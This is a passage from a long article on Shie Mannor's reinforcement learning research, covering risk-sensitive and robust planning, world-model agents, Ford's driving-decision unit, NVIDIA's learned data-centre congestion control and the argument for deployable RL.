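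Tamar and Mannor then worked with Yinlam Chow and Marco Pavone of Stanford on a result that connects risk with model error. Suppose a trip costs 10 on 95% of days and 100 on the other 5%. The worst tenth of days is half expensive and half ordinary, so the CVaR at 10% is 55. Now suppose the stated probabilities may be wrong, and an adversary can make any outcome up to ten times as likely. The adversary raises the chance of an expensive day from 5% to 50%, and the expected cost is again 55.

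Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, proved that this holds for a whole sequence of steps:

$$\text{CVaR}_{1/\eta}(C)\;=\;\max_{\delta_1\delta_2\cdots\delta_T\,\le\,\eta}\;\mathbb E_{\delta}[C]$$

Here $C$ is the total cost, and $\delta_t$ is the factor by which the adversary multiplies a transition's probability at step $t$. The product of these factors along any path can be at most $\eta$, so, as in the lightning paper, the worst case cannot happen at every step. If $\eta = 10$, an adversary who makes one bad step five times as likely can at most double the probability of the rest of that path.

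Chow and colleagues also proposed a form of value iteration that keeps track of the remaining budget, and tested it on a simulated vehicle crossing a grid of 3,312 positions with 80 obstacles. The planner used one map, and the researchers then randomly shifted obstacles by one cell to imitate mapping errors. In 400 runs, the policy that minimised average cost crashed more than 120 times, while the policy that minimised CVaR at 11% crashed 5 times. The cost of the CVaR policy's successful trips was only about 4% higher.

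Their proof that the method finds the best policy was wrong. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) gave a small counterexample in which the method fails however finely it tracks the budget. Delage, one of the four who found the error, was Mannor's co-author on percentile optimisation. The mistake is that the method lets the planner choose an action in each state after learning how the adversary has divided the budget among the states, whereas a real policy is fixed before the adversary chooses the worst division.

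In *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, Godbout and Durand (2025) showed that the method can make a policy look safer than it is. They also found an MDP in which no single policy of this kind is best at every starting level of risk, although Chow and colleagues had presented such a policy as one of the method's advantages. Godbout and Durand recommend training a separate policy for each level of risk. These findings don't affect the equation that links CVaR to model error, and the grid results still show a much safer policy, though not necessarily the safest.

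### Students and collaborators

Tamar was a postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley and later returned to the Technion as a faculty member. Xu had joined the National University of Singapore by 2012. Ofir Mebel's master's thesis at the Technion had the same main title as the lightning paper, and Mebel graduated with distinction.

Mannor's group page, last updated some years ago, lists the first jobs of the doctoral students who finished between 2014 and 2019. Daniel Mankowitz and Tom Zahavy joined Google DeepMind, as did Timothy Mann, a former postdoctoral researcher. Orly Avner went to Intel and Oren Anava to the hedge fund Voleon, while Kirill Dyagilev and Daniel Vainsencher took research posts at American universities. Three others, including Gal Dalal, joined a company that belonged to Ford. Esther Derman, then still a student in the group, was working on RL with uncertain parameters, continuing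 the line of research that Xu had begun at McGill.

### What remains in use, and the group's recent work

Robust MDPs are still an active field. Grand-Clément's lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) include a subsection on the lightning uncertainty set and cover the links to risk-averse planning. Much of the open work concerns problems with no natural end or discounting, where the aim is the best long-run average reward. In *Bellman Optimality of Average-Reward Robust Markov Decision Processes with a Constant Gain*, Wang and Si (2025) found conditions under which a robust version of the dynamic programming equation gives the right answer for such problems, and applied them to queues and stock control. Mean-variance planning also still lacks an efficient general solution, according to *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*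 (2025).

Mannor's own recent papers cover a wider range of topics. The Technion's list of his 2025 papers includes a proof that policy gradient methods converge to the best policy in average-reward MDPs, a method for forecasting electricity prices, and a system that plans and controls the movements of simulated characters in 3D scenes.

Mannor has also worked on world models, which are learned simulators where an agent can practise. In *M3* (2025), Lior Cohen, Kaixin Wang, Mannor and two colleagues trained an agent in a repeating cycle. The agent plays the real game for a while, the world model learns to predict what happens next, and the agent then improves its policy entirely inside the model.

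An agent that trains this way can learn to exploit the model's mistakes, so the model's quality limits the agent's performance. Cohen and colleagues addressed this with four separate predictors of the next observation. Where their predictions differ, the model probably has too little data, and the agent gets a bonus for going there. A robust planner would treat the same disagreement as a reason to stay away. Seeking it out makes sense in a video game, where a bad move does little harm and the data improve the model.

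They tested the agent on Atari 100K, a set of 26 games that allows only about two hours of play in each. It beat the human reference score in 13 games, and its median score reached human level, a first for a world-model agent that doesn't search ahead before each move.

Diffusion models produce detailed images by removing noise in many small steps, which makes it slow to simulate a game frame by frame. The group's next world-model paper, *Horizon Imagination* (Cohen, Nabati and colleagues, 2026), removes noise from several future frames in parallel. Its agent played as well with half the denoising steps.

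## Work in industry and the case for reinforcement learning that can be deployed

Mannor's work for companies has dealt with electricity grids, cars and data centres, where bad decisions cost money and can injure people. He has co-founded three start-ups, led a research unit for Ford and worked for NVIDIA. He has complained in print that most reinforcement learning research does little to make such uses possible.

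### Jether Energy Research

Jether Energy Research is the only one of the three start-ups named in the author note to Mannor and colleagues' textbook. Mannor founded it in January 2013 with Yair Wiener and Yuval Netzer, according to a company directory entry, Startupim's *Jether Energy*. The company predicts electricity generation, demand and grid stability, and helps customers manage risk and trade energy. It sells to large grid operators, renewable energy developers and financial institutions, mainly in the United States. Startupim lists 11 to 50 employees and one disclosed investment, seed funding from Susquehanna Growth Equity in January 2017, but gives no figures on forecast accuracy.

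The business is close to Mannor's university research. On his group's page, Mannor gives GARPUR, an EU-funded project on probabilistic models of grid reliability, as an example of his work on power grids. Gal Dalal wrote a doctoral thesis under him on optimising large power networks. Another doctoral student, Maayan Gal-on, studied how a learner can detect that its problem has changed, and went from the Technion to a research job at Jether.

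### Ford's unit for driving decisions

In August 2018 Mannor joined SAIPS, an Israeli computer-vision company that Ford had bought two years earlier, to lead a new unit. Ford put $12.5 million into it, according to Baumer's *Ford to Boost Israeli Computer Vision Subsidiary with $12.5 Million Investment* (2018). Globes' *Ford to develop car decision-making systems in Israel* gives the figure as $12 million, citing sources close to the company.

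SAIPS already made software that detected pedestrians and vehicles in bad weather and software that built 3D maps of cities. Mannor's unit had to work on the next step, deciding, often within a fraction of a second, how the car should respond to what it had detected. Four people from his laboratory came with him. Dalal, Eli Meirom and Assaf Hallak had recently finished their doctorates, and Elad Gilboa had been a postdoctoral researcher. Boris Sherman, a machine-learning specialist, was to lead the team under Mannor's overall direction.

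The unit's later history is only partly documented. Hallak left SAIPS in April 2020 and started at NVIDIA that June, according to The Org's *Assaf Hallak*. Dalal and Meirom also moved to NVIDIA. According to Dalal's NVIDIA staff profile, he co-founded Amooka-AI, a company that later became Ford's "L3 driving policy team". Level 3 (L3) cars drive themselves in some conditions, but a human must take over when prompted. The subject and dates fit Mannor's unit, so the two may have been the same group or may have merged. This is a guess, and any involvement by Mannor in Amooka-AI is unconfirmed.

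Ford then gave up on much of its self-driving work. In 2022 Ford and Volkswagen pulled out of Argo AI, a self-driving company they had backed together. Volkswagen had agreed in 2020 to invest $1 billion in cash in it (Fortune, 2022). SAIPS had taken part in that venture. In September 2023 Ford closed SAIPS and laid off all of its dozens of employees. Ford had turned to technology more likely to make money soon, according to CTech's *Ford shutting down SAIPS project responsible for developing autonomous vehicles*. At least three of Mannor's four recruits had left by then.

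Mannor worked on driving for Ford and is also one of the inventors on a May 2022 Ford patent for monitoring manufacturing operations.

### NVIDIA and congestion in data centres

Mannor's start date at NVIDIA is unconfirmed, but he was publishing with the company's researchers by December 2020 and listed NVIDIA Research as an affiliation in February 2021. The best-documented project from this period is about network congestion in data centres.

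Servers in a data centre send each other streams of data called flows. When the flows meeting at a switch together exceed its capacity, packets of data wait in a queue. Once the queue is full, the switch discards any further packets. Each sender therefore has to choose a rate fast enough to use the network well but slow enough not to clog it. Engineers have written rules for this by hand, such as DCQCN, Swift and HPCC. Each rule does well in the conditions its designers had in mind but can do badly in others.

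Tessler, Shpigelman and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Datacenter Congestion Control*, a paper with Mannor and Dalal among its authors, gave the job to an RL agent. A separate copy of the agent controls each flow. It observes only that flow's sending rate and the round-trip time, which is how long a packet takes to reach its destination and return. It gets no information about the other flows, not even how many there are. Its action is a number between 0.8 and 1.2, by which it multiplies the sending rate. Since the action is relative, the same policy can work on fast and slow networks. The reward is

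$$r=-\Big(\text{target}-\frac{\text{RTT}}{\text{base RTT}}\,\sqrt{\text{rate}}\Big)^2$$

where RTT is the round-trip time, and base RTT is what it would be in an empty network. The best possible reward is zero, and an agent gets it when the product on the right equals the target.

Suppose two flows share a link, one using 64% of the capacity and the other 36%, and congestion has doubled the round-trip time. Multiplying 2 by the square root of each flow's share gives $2\times0.8=1.6$ and $2\times0.6=1.2$. If the target is 1.4, the faster flow gets a higher reward by slowing down and the slower one by speeding up, until each uses about half of the link. The reward produces this fair split even though neither agent can measure fairness, because flows in the same queue have about the same delay.

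Standard RL methods failed at this task. Many of them learn by varying their actions at random and keeping those that increase the reward. When many agents do this at the same time, each agent's surroundings keep changing and the network never stabilizes. Tessler and colleagues had written the reward formula themselves, so they could calculate from it which way to adjust the policy, which therefore needs no randomness. Training lowers the rate the policy chooses in situations where the product is above the target and raises it where the product is below.

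They trained the agent in a simulator with two, four and eight senders and a single receiver, then tested it with up to 8,192 flows. At that size, Swift and HPCC lost packets for long periods, while the RL agent kept the switch 92% busy. DCQCN did better in this test, keeping the switch 95% busy and sharing capacity more evenly, with a queueing delay of 12 microseconds against the agent's 42. But when short bursts of traffic interrupted a long transfer, the agent recovered within a reasonable time and DCQCN did not. The case for the RL policy was that it coped with every test, although it did not perform best in all of them. Robust planning has a similar aim, but this method uses no uncertainty set.

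### Making the policy fast enough

The agent runs on a server's network card, and the cards of the time were not built to run neural networks. In the first hardware trial, each decision took about 400 microseconds, compared with about one microsecond for the hand-written rules. With 2,000 flows, the agent used 72% of the switch's capacity, while Swift used 83%.

Fuhrer, Shpigelman and colleagues, again including Mannor, set out to fix this in *Implementing Reinforcement Learning Datacenter Congestion Control in NVIDIA NICs* (2022). A packet's round trip in such a network takes around 10 microseconds, so they allowed about two for a decision. The network card's processor has only hundreds of bytes of memory for the task and cannot do floating-point arithmetic, the usual way of handling fractions. The original neural network had 2,753 weights.

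A smaller network with simpler arithmetic still took 450 microseconds. Fuhrer and colleagues then replaced the layer that stored information about earlier steps with a short window of recent history as input, which cut the time to 17 microseconds. Finally, they switched to decision trees, chains of if-else questions that a simple processor can answer very quickly. Trees are hard to train by trial and error because RL usually improves a policy through many tiny adjustments to its weights, but copying an existing good policy is an ordinary learning problem with known right answers. They recorded what the trained network observed and did, then fitted up to ten small trees to the record, each correcting the errors left by the earlier trees. The result needs at most 150 operations and takes 0.9 microseconds.

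They compared the three versions on real cards, with 64 flows heading for one receiver:

| Policy | Decision time (microseconds) | Share of capacity carrying useful data | Packets lost per flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network with memory | 450 | 33% | about 60,000 |
| Neural network with recent history | 17 | 31% | about 60,000 |
| Decision trees | 0.9 | 86% | 1.6 |

In a simulation that gave the trees and the 17-microsecond network the same decision time, the two performed almost identically, so the networks did badly on real cards because they reacted slowly. With only 16 flows, speed mattered less, and both networks slightly outperformed the trees.

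Fuhrer and colleagues also ran the trees on a cluster of 64 servers. When all the servers sent data to each other, the RL policy delivered more useful data than DCQCN and Swift, with less delay, at every size they tried. When many servers sent to one, DCQCN delivered slightly more, but with far longer delays. With 4,096 flows in that test, the RL policy lost an average of 2.8 packets per flow, Swift 9.1 and DCQCN 25.7. The RL policy did worse with tiny 32-byte messages because it slowed down unnecessarily.

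The comparison has limits. Swift has no official implementation, so the researchers wrote their own, and they left out HPCC because their switches lacked the measurements it needs. The traffic came from standard benchmarks, not customers. In 2021 Tessler and colleagues wrote that the algorithm was on its way into a product for some of the world's largest data centres, but neither paper reports results from any of those data centres.

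Ketabi, Chen and colleagues (2023) doubted that this kind of direct control was practical. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Optimizing Congestion Control in Data Centers*, they argued that systems that learn online cannot settle quickly enough for a data centre. They instead used RL to tune the settings of an existing hand-written rule, and reported round-trip times 40% shorter than with fixed settings. Their objection applies less to the NVIDIA method, which is trained entirely beforehand and runs a fixed policy on the card.

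Besides the video and image work, Mannor's 2025 papers with the company include *SoftTreeMax*, written with Dalal, Hallak and others. It combines policy gradients with the kind of tree search that the prize-winning 2019 paper analysed.

### Why RL often fails in practice

Mannor set out what he thinks a usable system needs in a post on his group's website. Mannor, in *Why does reinforcement learning not work (for you)?*, starts from a common experience. An engineer tries a well-known RL algorithm on a real problem, gets poor results, tries another, and gets poor results again. The post has no date, but it cites work from October 2019. Mannor's diagnosis is that researchers put their effort into algorithms, when most of the difficulty lies in defining the problem. He proposes five principles for judging a system:

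- Accountability: it can explain its actions, such as why a car braked or crossed a lane.
- Adaptivity: it works in conditions that were rare in training, and when other drivers react to what it does.
- Awareness: it can tell when it is performing badly, so that a car can hand control back to the driver.
- Life-cycle consciousness: engineers can test and debug it, and can check that it still works after they replace some other part of the car.
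- Scalability: it improves with more data and computing power.

In Mannor's view, DQN, the method DeepMind's researchers used to master Atari games, satisfies only the last of these. He considers mastering Go a great exercise in scalability and nothing more. Pessimists held that RL worked only with huge amounts of data and on problems where a method could overfit the test itself. Mannor wrote that there was so far "no indication that the pessimists are wrong".

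The congestion project does fairly well by these standards. Much of its success came from a carefully designed reward, which fits Mannor's point about defining the problem. The policy also adapted to thousands of flows after training on eight or fewer. It is accountable in that Fuhrer and colleagues could work out how it behaves by feeding it made-up situations. When a quiet network suddenly becomes congested, the policy cuts the sending rate by 11%. If the congestion continues, it cuts by only 6%, which makes sense because the other flows are slowing down too. DCQCN instead cuts harder as the warnings continue. The project is weakest on awareness, since neither paper describes a way for the agent to detect that it is doing badly and hand over to a simpler rule.

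In the 2022 lecture that the American Technion Society reported, Mannor blamed the slow progress of self-driving cars on the difficulty of recognising things, not on the way researchers choose their problems. The two explanations are compatible, since a car that can't identify an object needs awareness even more.

### The argument for deployable RL

In *Towards Deployable RL*, Mannor and Tamar (2023) turned these complaints into a criticism of the whole field. They defined deployable RL as RL that works in practice and is worth its cost, and blamed five habits for holding it back.

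Researchers tailor their methods to a few benchmarks, such as Atari games and simulated robots, and solving these has little practical value. They concentrate on how much data an algorithm needs, while a company may care more about engineering time, stability and ease of debugging. A benchmark also comes with its states, actions and rewards already defined, although choosing them is a large part of the work in a real application. Theorists study small, finite models that match no real system. Well-funded laboratories can run experiments that others can't afford, which makes results hard to compare. Researchers also publicise impressive successes but almost never report failures.

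The criticism of theory covers much of Mannor's own work. He and Tamar call regret minimisation "overly pessimistic", and Mannor wrote his doctoral thesis about it. They admit to making mistakes themselves but deliberately name no examples. This is polite to colleagues, but it makes their criticisms harder to check.

Their main remedy is to replace benchmarks with challenges. A benchmark exists to compare algorithms, whereas a challenge is a problem that somebody wants solved, by RL or any other means. Researchers who contribute a good challenge should get credit for it. Those who work on one should report measurable progress and how much computing power they used, so that their results can be compared with those of projects that used a similar amount. Theorists should tie their papers to a specific challenge and also study practical matters such as debugging and declining performance. The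 third proposal is that RL researchers develop design patterns for testing and maintaining their systems. The term comes from software engineering, where a design pattern is a reusable outline of a solution.

This case rests on the claim that "at present, RL is uneconomical to deploy". Mannor's success at NVIDIA helps explain why. To replace a set of hand-written rules, the team needed a realistic simulator, a purpose-built reward, a new learning algorithm and then a second project to make the policy fit on the network card. Most companies with a control problem cannot spread that cost over a large number of sales, as NVIDIA can with its network cards.

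A blogger disputed the diagnosis in an undated reply, *On RL Stagnation*. The blogger argues that unequal resources and careless experiments are problems in other fields too, so they can't explain why RL seems stuck. The blogger also accuses Mannor and Tamar of confusing RL with its applications. RL had found faster ways to multiply matrices and new ways to lay out computer chips, and the blogger thinks people overlook such results because few of them ever need to do either. The blogger thinks researchers should keep working on general algorithms and try to reduce the time training takes rather than the amount of data it uses.

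According to the reply, companies also have little reason to supply challenges, because robots are expensive to give away and a firm with valuable medical data or a good simulator may gain more by keeping it private. Mannor and Tamar hoped that industrial laboratories would take the lead, but they did not explain what those laboratories would get in return.

Language models are the biggest exception to the economic claim. OpenAI had used RL with human ratings to train ChatGPT, which appeared a month before the essay. Since 2024, developers have also used RL to train models on mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answer and so provide the reward cheaply. Millions of people can use the same model, which spreads the cost much as selling network cards does. These models are also far more general than the single-purpose systems that Mannor and Tamar considered more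 promising in 2023.

RL's role in physical machines is less clear. Robot makers use RL in simulation to teach legged robots to walk. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities, but their developers also rely on other methods, such as learning from recorded human driving. Some of Mannor's former students have also worked on deployment. One worked at Meta on deploying RL algorithms and improving the company's auction systems, according to the web page *Short Bio*.
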